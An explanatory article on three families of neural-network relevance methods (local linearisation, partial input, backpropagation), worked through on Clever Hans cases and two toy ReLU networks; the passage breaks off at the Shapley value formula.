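# Three families of relevance methods for neural networks: local linearisation, partial input and backpropagation

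## What is a relevance score, and what are the three families of methods?

A relevance score is a number that expresses how much one feature of an input mattered to one output of a neural network. The feature may be a pixel, a word or a piece on a game board. Researchers also call the score attribution, importance or saliency. The scores of all the features of one input make up a relevance map, usually shown as a heatmap with red where a feature raised the output and blue where it lowered it. The methods that compute these scores belong to explainable AI, the part of machine learning that tries to let people inspect the decisions of complex models.

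### The horse and the source tag

The best-known use of relevance maps involves photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty classes of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the local texture of an image in a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to it. They were compared by mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above pictures that do not. Over all twenty classes the network was clearly better, at 72.12% against 59.99%, but on horses the two were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

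The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores backwards from the output to the pixels, and got very different relevance maps for the neural network and the Fisher vector classifier on horse pictures. The neural network's high scores lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the benchmark carried such a tag, but neither the organisers nor the participants of the PASCAL challenge noticed for years. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the benchmark's makers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark.

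A map like this suggests what a classifier relies on, but that still needs to be tested. Lapuschkin and colleagues did so by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. It had a similar weakness with boats, where the relevance lay mostly on the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

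Many of the same researchers had reported the tag four years earlier in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), and concluded from it that test error does not predict well whether a model has learned good features. Such behaviour is called "Clever Hans" after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of whoever asked the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites the case to argue that a correct output does not show how a model arrived at it.

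Retellings often omit that the classifier that relied on the tag was not a neural network. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective from one of the Berlin institutes behind the work, mentions only "an image classifier", which a reader could easily take to mean a neural network. The neural network in the comparison did not depend on the tag, but it had a different fault. The software padded pictures to make them square, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, which the network used as a sign of an aeroplane. Nobody noticed this when looking through the maps of all twenty classes by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they had a program sort the maps into clusters.

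### What a method has to work with

Every method below starts from a trained network. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, treat such a network as a function f that takes features x1, …, xd and returns a score measuring the evidence for one class. The decision is made by comparing this score with a threshold or with the scores of the other classes.

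Inside, the network consists of layers of simple units. The most common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise it passes on zero:

a = max(0, w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b)

A linear model uses the same weights for every input, so one list of weights explains the whole model. In a ReLU network, each ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, so a feature that matters a great deal in one picture may not matter at all in the next. Relevance methods therefore explain one decision at a time. For a network that recognises ships, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the relevance on the wheelhouse in one picture and on the sails or the bow in another. The average of the relevance maps over many pictures showed only that ships tend to be in the middle.

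The gradient of f is the list of its partial derivatives. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, which multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from the feature to the output and adds up the products. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For y = 3·max(0, 2x − 1), the unit is on at x = 1, so the derivative is 3·1·2 = 6. At x = 0.2 the unit is off and the derivative is 0. Backpropagation works from the output towards the input, so it obtains the derivatives for all features in a single pass.

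A gradient describes how a small change in a feature would affect the output, not how much the feature contributed to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose the capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, and someone has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, so the first ranks higher by contribution.

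A contribution can only be measured by comparison with something. In the example, the comparison is with an investment of zero. For a network, it is with a reference input that stands for "nothing present", such as a black image (many papers call this a baseline). The choice of reference input affects the scores. For example, some methods multiply a feature's weight by its difference from the reference value. With a black reference image, they give every black pixel a score of zero, even when the object in the picture is black.

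The word "local" has two meanings. Ancona and colleagues call a score local if it measures the effect of a small change in an input, and global if it measures the input's contribution to the output. Samek and colleagues, like most of the field, call an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns the model as a whole, for instance by showing the input that maximises a class score. All relevance scores are local in this second sense.

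### The three families

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) sort the methods that explain individual decisions of a trained network into three families: local linearisation, partial input and what they call "heuristic backpropagation".

Local linearisation approximates a nonlinear network with a linear function near a given input. People can interpret a linear function because each feature has one weight, so if the approximation is good enough, the weights serve as an explanation. Gradient maps, the simplest methods in this family, use the gradient at the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many points scattered around the input. LIME runs the network on samples from around the input and fits a linear function to the results, so it doesn't need the gradient.

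Partial-input methods evaluate the network with some of the features missing. An ordinary network needs a value for every feature, so these methods have to construct a characteristic function, which assigns a value to every subset of the features. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where the function gives what each coalition of players could earn. The standard construction keeps the known features fixed and averages the network's output over the values that the missing ones might take. Some methods, such as Rate-Distortion Explanations and Anchors, then look for a small set of features that is enough to preserve the decision. Others approximate Shapley values, which average a feature's marginal contribution over all possible orders of adding the features.

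Backpropagation-based methods send scores from the output back to the input, layer by layer, as ordinary backpropagation does with derivatives, but they replace the chain rule with other rules. Wäldchen and colleagues list deconvolution, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LRP. These methods are fast enough to run in real time. The label "heuristic" reflects the complaint that their inventors specify how to compute the scores but leave their meaning to be worked out afterwards. Shapley values have a clearer meaning because they are the only scores that satisfy a certain list of fairness conditions. The complaint partly applies to the partial-input family too, since exact Shapley values take too long to compute for a large network, and the practical shortcuts lose the guarantees.

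All three families also depend, in one form or another, on what the network would output for a different input, which is a weakness because that input is often unlike anything the network was trained on. Real photographs occupy only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. A photograph with random pixels pasted over half of it lies outside this region and is called an off-manifold input. Training shapes the network's behaviour on the manifold but does little to constrain it elsewhere. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every real photograph and still receive quite different relevance maps.

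Off-manifold inputs arise differently in each method. LIME samples them directly, and partial-input methods produce them when they fill in missing features badly. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input that training may never have covered. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LRP compare actual values with baseline values at every layer, which makes the comparison harder to see. The problem is less severe for board games, since a random arrangement of Connect Four pieces can be a legal position if it has the right number of each colour. This is one reason Wäldchen and colleagues test the methods on that game.

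### Other ways to sort the methods

The three-way grouping is not standard. Ancona and colleagues sort methods into two groups by how they compute scores. Perturbation-based methods alter or remove features, run the network again and record the change in the output, so they take more computation as the number of features grows. Backpropagation-based methods, in their sense, compute all the scores in one or a few forward and backward passes. This second group includes both LRP and every method that uses the gradient.

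The review by Samek and colleagues has four families: interpretable local surrogates (simple models that stand in for the network near one input), occlusion analysis, gradient-based techniques, and LRP. They sort methods by technique and say they aim to show the range of available methods rather than divide the field by a single principle. LRP gets its own family in a review written largely by its inventors, who admit to a "slightly biased point of view".

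The table shows where some common methods fall, including two not yet mentioned. Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records the drop in the score. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one. A dash means the scheme does not classify the method.

| Method | Wäldchen and colleagues | Ancona and colleagues | Samek and colleagues |
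|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | local linearisation | backpropagation-based | gradient-based |
| LIME | local linearisation | – | local surrogate |
| Anchors | partial input | – | local surrogate |
| Shapley approximations | partial input | – | occlusion analysis |
| Occlusion | – | perturbation-based | occlusion analysis |
| Integrated gradients | – | backpropagation-based | gradient-based |
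| LRP | heuristic backpropagation | backpropagation-based | a family of its own |

For choosing software, how much computation and model access a method needs may matter most, and the two older schemes are useful for comparing these. The three-way grouping is better suited to asking what a score means. A gradient and an LRP score come from very similar computations, but the gradient is the slope of the network's function, whereas the meaning of the LRP score depends on the rules chosen for it. None of the schemes has sharp boundaries. DeepSHAP, for example, fits into two of the three families because it uses backpropagation to approximate Shapley values.

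### Two small networks

On a real network nobody knows the correct relevance scores in advance. It helps to have examples so small that one can see everything they do. The two below have two features and a single ReLU unit each:

OR network: y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

AND network: y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Their outputs on the four binary inputs match the logical operations after which they are named.

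| x1 | x2 | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), and the reference input is (0, 0). Both networks output 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (0, 0). What scores should x1 and x2 receive?

The two features are interchangeable in both formulas, so it would be odd if their scores differed. Intuitions diverge on what the scores should be. If a relevance score is a share of the output, the 1 is split evenly and the OR and AND networks get identical maps. That seems to miss a difference between them, because either feature is enough by itself in the OR network, while both must be present in the AND network. If a relevance score is instead what would be lost without a feature, removing x1 from the AND network makes the output fall to 0. In the OR network, removing either feature alone loses nothing,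 although the output would not be 1 if both were missing.

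## How does local linearisation produce relevance scores?

In local linearisation, the relevance scores are the weights of a linear function that approximates the network near the input. The simplest choice is the tangent to the network's function at the input, which gives the gradient map.

### The gradient map

In a linear classifier, the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly that pixel can affect the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried this idea over to deep networks with a first-order Taylor expansion. If a is the input to explain, then for inputs x close to a,

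f(x) ≈ f(a) + g1·(x1 − a1) + … + gd·(xd − ad)

where gi is the partial derivative of f with respect to feature i at a. The right-hand side is linear in x, and its weights g1, …, gd make up the gradient map. Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique for Bayesian classification in 2010, as Simonyan and colleagues acknowledge.

A single backward pass gives the whole map. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. They used the raw class score rather than the probability computed from it, because changing the image can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others.

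To test whether the maps highlight the right object, Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Their program took the top 5% of pixels in each map as a seed and used colour to grow it into a full outline. They added the colour step because a gradient map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so the results depended partly on that step as well as on the maps. The program failed on 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on the objects' locations, while their network had trained only on class labels.

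At (1, 1), the ReLU of the OR network receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so it is off and both derivatives of the output are 0. The ReLU of the AND network receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it is on and both derivatives are 1. The gradient maps are (0, 0) for OR and (1, 1) for AND. They distinguish the two networks, which an even split of the output would not do. But the OR map gives both features a relevance of 0, even though the network's output would fall to 0 if both features were removed.

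The scores do at least have an exact meaning. For example, a gradient of 0 for the OR network accurately describes the effect of small changes to its input. Wäldchen and colleagues complain that relevance scores often lack a clear meaning, but they exempt gradient maps from this criticism.

### Sensitivity and contribution

As the two investments showed, a gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car detector, whose gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car but not what makes it a car. They use squared derivatives as sensitivity scores, which add up to the squared length of the gradient. That total measures how steep the function is at the input and has no fixed relation to the size of the output.

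Multiplying each derivative by the feature's distance from its reference value turns sensitivity into contribution. When the reference input is zero, this method is called "gradient times input". A feature then scores high only if it is present and the network responds to it. In a ReLU network without biases, the scores sum exactly to the output because doubling the input doubles the output.

Most networks have biases, including the two small ones. In the AND network, gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1·1 = 1, for a total of 2, but the output is 1. The difference is due to the bias of −1 inside the ReLU. In the OR network, each feature scores 0·1 = 0, although the output is also 1. Gradient times input therefore lacks completeness, the property that the scores sum to the output minus the output at the reference input.

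Many other methods are complete, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows how far their scores can differ from gradient times input. The result covers every complete method that gives zero to any feature the model ignores and scores the sum of two models by adding their separate scores. For a smooth model, the scores of any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the reference input, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only limited changes in the scores, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's largest curvature. These methods therefore give nearly the same scores on a nearly linear model.

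Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing them slightly, but the bound is much less useful there. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with all its curvature in the kinks where units switch on and off, so the curvature of the smoothed version grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks. In the OR network, for example, a complete method that treats the two features alike must give each of them 1/2, but gradient times input gives each 0, so the remainder is the entire score.

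Multiplying by the input also changes how a map looks, sometimes misleadingly. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the product even where the gradient has none. A viewer may then attribute the photograph's sharpness to the network. They also found the sign of the gradient hard to use in photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background can have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both count as evidence for "ball". They got clearer maps for everyday photographs by using absolute values, but the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

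### Saturation and noisy gradients

The zero gradient of the OR network is a case of saturation, where a feature has a large effect overall but the function is flat at the input. With x2 at 1, lowering x1 from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the output starts to fall only when x1 + x2 drops below 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the product is still zero.

The same thing happens in large networks. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, faded a photograph step by step into a plain replacement image and recorded the output of Inception V3, a well-known image classifier. Where the network was very confident, the output was flat and the gradient close to zero. This is a problem because people often want explanations for confident decisions. Integrated gradients is one attempt to avoid it.

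Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look noisy, with high scores on scattered pixels. The network may rely on those pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives change sharply with very small changes to the input. They took one photograph, added a tiny amount of random noise to it in small steps, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

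In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues give a mathematical account of such jumps. They built networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

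This happens because the gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path counts only if every ReLU along it is on. Suppose each unit is on for half of all inputs, independently from one input to another. Of the paths that are active for one input, each layer halves the fraction that is also active for a second input, leaving 1/2^L after L layers. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, so it is about 0.001 after ten layers.

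In residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly with depth. With the usual normalisation of the layers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For one 100-layer design, the formula gives a correlation of 0.7.

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why deep networks are hard to train, and their theorem covers untrained networks with random weights. They expect training to reduce the effect. The theorem also assumes pairs of inputs that share only half of their active units in each layer, but two nearly identical photographs will usually share more. The theorem makes noisy gradients in deep networks plausible, but the measurement by Smilkov and colleagues is more direct evidence because it was made on a trained classifier.

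### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at a single point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be steadier. SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise to the input n times, computes the gradient map of each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(a) = (1/n)·[g(a + e1) + … + g(a + en)]

Here g is the gradient and each e is a fresh draw of noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging a function's gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of its average, so with enough samples SmoothGrad approximates the ordinary gradient of a blurred version of the network.

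In the small networks, each feature's score is the share of noisy copies for which the ReLU is on. With σ = 0.5 for each feature, the sum x1 + x2 has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5·√2 ≈ 0.707. The ReLU of the OR network is on when the sum is below 1, which is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. This happens in 7.9% of copies, so both features get a score of 0.079. The ReLU of the AND network is on in the other 92.1%, so both of its features get 0.921.

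The noise makes the OR scores nonzero, by an amount that depends on σ. As σ shrinks, the scores return to 0 and 1. As σ grows, they all approach 0.5 and no longer distinguish the two networks.

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They chose these settings by eye, since nobody knows the correct relevance map for a photograph. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. When a picture contained two objects, such as a cat and a dog, SmoothGrad was also better at assigning each class's relevance to the right object.

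A tidier map might still be less accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range. A white pixel is already at its maximum, so it is brighter than white in half of the noisy copies. The same happens in the calculation above, where half of the copies have x1 above 1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples, puts their share at up to 12.62%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) lists two methods related to SmoothGrad. NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad adds it to both.

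### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) only has to run the model and read its output, so it also works on models that have no useful gradient, such as random forests. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method. By January 2025, more than 21,000 preprints had cited that paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

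1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. The standard software uses an algorithm called quickshift and typically produces between 60 and 100 of them. For a text, the features are words.
2. Draw random masks, 1,000 by default. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, z1, …, zd, that keeps some superpixels and removes the rest. A removed superpixel gets a uniform colour, either its own average colour (the default) or a fixed one such as black.
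3. Run the network on every masked image and record the class score.
4. Give each masked image a weight that falls with its distance D from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/h²), where h is the kernel width (also called the bandwidth). A small h means that only lightly masked images count.
5. Fit a linear function β0 + β1·z1 + … + βd·zd to the recorded scores by weighted least squares. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select K superpixels with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and then refit those K.
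6. Use the coefficients β1, …, βd as relevance scores. Most software highlights the superpixels with the highest ones, usually five.

Step 3 takes most of the time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to produce an explanation for the Inception network, whereas a gradient map needs a single backward pass.

Ribeiro et al. tested LIME on models whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. These models suit LIME well because they depend on which words are present, as LIME's own linear function does.

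In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME could reveal this flaw because snow fills whole superpixels. But they also note that no set of superpixels can explain why a model would label every sepia-toned picture "retro".

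### LIME on the two networks

With two features there are four masks, so we can compute the regression exactly. Removing a feature sets it to 0. Each removed feature multiplies a mask's weight by w, a number between 0 and 1. This weighting is Ribeiro and colleagues' kernel with Euclidean distance between masks and w = exp(−1/h²).

| Mask (z1, z2) | Weight | OR network | AND network |
|---|---|---|---|
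| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | w | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | w | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | w² | 0 | 0 |

Keeping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + w) would give these same weights. When features are independent, a feature's regression coefficient is the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent.

In the OR network, the output is always 1 when x1 is present. When x1 is absent, the output is 1 only if x2 is present, which has probability 1/(1 + w). The coefficient of x1 is therefore 1 − 1/(1 + w) = w/(1 + w). In the AND network, the average output is 1/(1 + w) when x1 is present and 0 when it is absent, so the coefficient is 1/(1 + w). By symmetry, x2 gets the same score as x1 in each network.

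| Method | Score per feature, OR | Score per feature, AND |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| LIME, h = 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| LIME, h = 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| LIME, h = 2 | 0.438 | 0.562 |
| LIME, all masks weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LIME's relevance scores depend on the kernel width h. With a very narrow kernel, LIME compares the full input with the input minus one feature, and removing one feature does not change the OR network's output. With a very wide kernel, it averages the effect of the feature over all combinations of the others. Both are sensible things to measure, but a user who leaves h at its default unknowingly measures something between the two.

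With equal weights, the fitted functions are 0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 for OR and −0.25 + 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 for AND. They differ only in the constant, which a relevance map does not include.

### What the coefficients depend on

Garreau and Mardaoui derived formulas for the coefficients that image LIME approaches as the number of masks grows. If the network is linear, a superpixel's coefficient is each pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel and its replacement, summed over the superpixel. LIME therefore measures contribution relative to a reference input, and on linear models the kernel width does not affect these coefficients.

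The replacement colour affects the scores. By default, LIME fills a removed superpixel with its own average colour, so removing a uniform patch doesn't change the image, and the patch's score is close to zero however the network uses it. This default would work badly for the aeroplane classifier that relied on plain blue padding, because LIME would replace the blue with the same blue.

They also analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape falls within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If it is spread over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide. For p = 2 this is 0.5, as in the AND network. For p = 5 each gets about 0.06, and the five together get only 0.31. An object that the network needs in full can therefore look faint in the map because the segmentation cut it into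 many pieces.

With the default image settings, the linear function is only loosely local. It mostly describes how the network behaves on images with around half their content missing. The software keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2, so with 60 superpixels about 99% of the masks remove between 20 and 40 of them. The default weights mildly favour masks that remove fewer superpixels, falling from about 0.76 when 20 are removed to 0.24 when 40 are. In the paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, the number of superpixels to keep is itself drawn at random, which produces more images that resemble the original.

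For tabular data, LIME sorts the values of each feature into four bins and records whether a sample falls into the same bin as the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a version of this method on linear models in *Explaining the Explainer*. They found that each coefficient is proportional to the corresponding partial derivative, so features that the model ignores get zero. But the factor of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight further unused features, the coefficients of x1 and x2 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep.

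When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient became zero. The coefficient depends on the difference between the feature's average value inside the bin and its average value outside. At certain widths the two averages are equal, and a feature that matters as much as any other gets a score of zero. They conclude that one shouldn't read much into the size of the coefficients.

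If this can happen with a linear model, it is likely to happen with more complicated ones too. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that slight changes in kernel width considerably altered the coefficients on a standard set of 1,000 German credit applications, and that there is no way to pick the right width when the true importance of the features is unknown. *Green LIME* (2025) also describes the choice of width as unsettled. A strongly curved model needs a narrow kernel, but the curvature may vary across the input space, and the user can't see it.

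### Variation between runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same image can give different scores. According to *Green LIME*, this instability is the most frequent criticism of the method. Drawing more samples reduces the variation. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 20 times on a linear model of house prices, with 1,000 samples per run, and the coefficients stayed close to the values that their theory predicts.

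For images, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients stabilise once the number of samples is large enough. The guarantee is very weak because the required number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the software's default of ν = 0.25, the second factor alone is about 6·10^27. In practice the coefficients stabilise with far fewer samples, and Garreau and Mardaoui's five runs with 1,000 masks on a handwritten digit agreed well with the theory.

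A narrow kernel makes matters worse because hardly any random masks land near the original. With 60 superpixels, the chance that a mask removes at most one of them is about 5 in 10^17. *GLIME* (2023) proposes building the weighting into the sampling, so that the masks are drawn from the neighbourhood of the input. The calculation for the two small networks did the same. It kept each feature with probability 1/(1 + w) and weighted all masks equally, which gives the same coefficients as weighting the masks after sampling, without wasting samples on masks with negligible weight.

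This removes the random variation but doesn't determine which width to use. Visani and colleagues propose choosing the width by trading off two criteria, but *Green LIME* notes that this requires many runs of LIME and therefore a lot of computation. Knab and colleagues group the many variants of LIME by the problem they address, including poor locality, poor fit, instability and slowness, and warn that solving one problem can make another worse.

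Much of the instability may come from the superpixels. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a network that classifies scanned documents and measured how well repeated runs agreed on the ranking of the regions. A score of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The average agreement was 0.43 with quickshift superpixels and 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm. It was 0.93 with boxes that character-recognition software drew around the printed text, and 0.98 with a plain four-by-four grid.

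The text boxes also made it easier to see that the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of this dataset that superpixels often hid. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segmentation is part of the explanation method, not a neutral first step.

Some of the gain probably has the simpler cause that a regression with 16 coefficients needs fewer samples than one with hundreds. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, the agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.62. Stable scores also don't guarantee a good approximation. Even with the best segmentation, the linear function accounted for only 57% of the variation in the network's output.

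## How can a network be evaluated on only part of its input?

LIME paints over superpixels because an image classifier cannot run on an image with missing pixels. All partial-input methods face the same difficulty. We have to define what it means to remove some of a network's d features before we can ask what it would output without them.

### The characteristic function

The usual definition is an average. If S is the set of known features, the characteristic function v(S) is the network's expected output given those features:

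v(S) = E[f(X) | X agrees with x on S]

Here x is the input to explain and X is a random input from the data. When S contains every feature, v(S) is the network's output at x. When S is empty, v(S) is the average output over all inputs. If S is the left half of a photograph, v(S) is the average class score over all photographs with exactly that left half. Lundberg and Lee built the widely used SHAP method (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

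A collection of photographs is unlikely to contain another with exactly the same left half, so in practice every method computes something easier. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods, including LIME, and finds that three choices determine each one: how to remove features, which quantity to measure (such as the class score or the size of the error), and how to combine the results for many subsets into one explanation. These choices are independent of each other, and the paper recombines them into more than 60 new methods.

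### Ways to fill the gap

The rules for removing features differ mainly in how well the replacement values fit the features that remain.

| Rule | Source of the missing values | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference value | one stand-in, such as zero or grey | the stand-in may itself be evidence for some class |
| Independent random values | a separate random draw for each feature | the values fit neither each other nor the known features |
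| Random example | one other input from the data, which supplies all the missing values | the values fit each other but not the known features |
| Generative model | a model trained to complete partial inputs | the values are only as realistic as the model |
| True conditional distribution | real inputs that share the known features | such inputs are rarely available |

Blurring, another common choice for images, doesn't fully remove information. Covert and colleagues point out that a large object such as a mountain is still visible after blurring.

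The first three rules often produce off-manifold inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla et al., 2020) illustrates this with a handwritten digit. Keeping some of its pixels and taking the rest from other digits produces a jumble of strokes that no one would write.

The last two rules aim at realistic inputs, but a second network, called a surrogate, can also approximate the conditional average without generating any inputs. It is trained to predict the first network's output from inputs with random features hidden. Because the surrogate doesn't receive the hidden features, it minimises squared error by predicting v(S), the average output over all the values those features might have had, given the visible ones.

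Frye and colleagues measured the mean squared error between each rule's v(S) and the network's output on the full input, over many inputs and subsets. On handwritten digits, the error was 0.0448 for values from random examples, 0.0257 for a generative model and 0.0121 for a surrogate. For a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, they could compute the conditional average directly from the data. Its error was 0.0436, and the surrogate's was 0.0441. The conditional average has the lowest possible error on this measure by construction, so the comparison shows how well the other rules approximate it but can't establish that it is the right thing to compute. A new surrogate must be trained for each network, whereas one generative model can be used for many networks trained on the same data.

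Some architectures can leave features out altogether. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 14 × 14 = 196 of them, and combines information from different patches using weights called attention. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, remove a patch by blocking all attention to it. This avoids having to choose a replacement colour, but an image with missing patches is still off-manifold for a network that has only seen whole images. They therefore fine-tune a copy of the network on images with random patches missing and use it as a surrogate. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta avoid the problem by hiding features while training the network they want to explain.

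### Occlusion

The simplest use of a characteristic function is to remove one feature at a time and record how much the output falls:

occlusion score of feature i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

*Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) traces this line of research to Zeiler and Fergus, who covered parts of images with grey masks. This method, called occlusion, works on any architecture. With a fixed reference value, an input with d features takes d + 1 runs of the network, one for the full input and one for each feature.

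For the two small networks, let a missing feature be 0. Removing either feature leaves the OR network's output at 1 and lowers the AND network's to 0, so the occlusion scores are (0, 0) for OR and (1, 1) for AND. These scores happen to equal the gradient maps. They add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND instead of 1, so occlusion, like gradient times input, lacks completeness.

The zeros for OR show a weakness that matters in practice. If a network can recognise a face from either eye, covering one eye does not change the output, so both eyes get a score of zero. A larger mask would cover both eyes but would not separate their contributions. Measuring what each eye contributes also requires covering it when other features are already missing.

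### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this in 1953, for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. The Shapley value of feature i is

φi = (1/d) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

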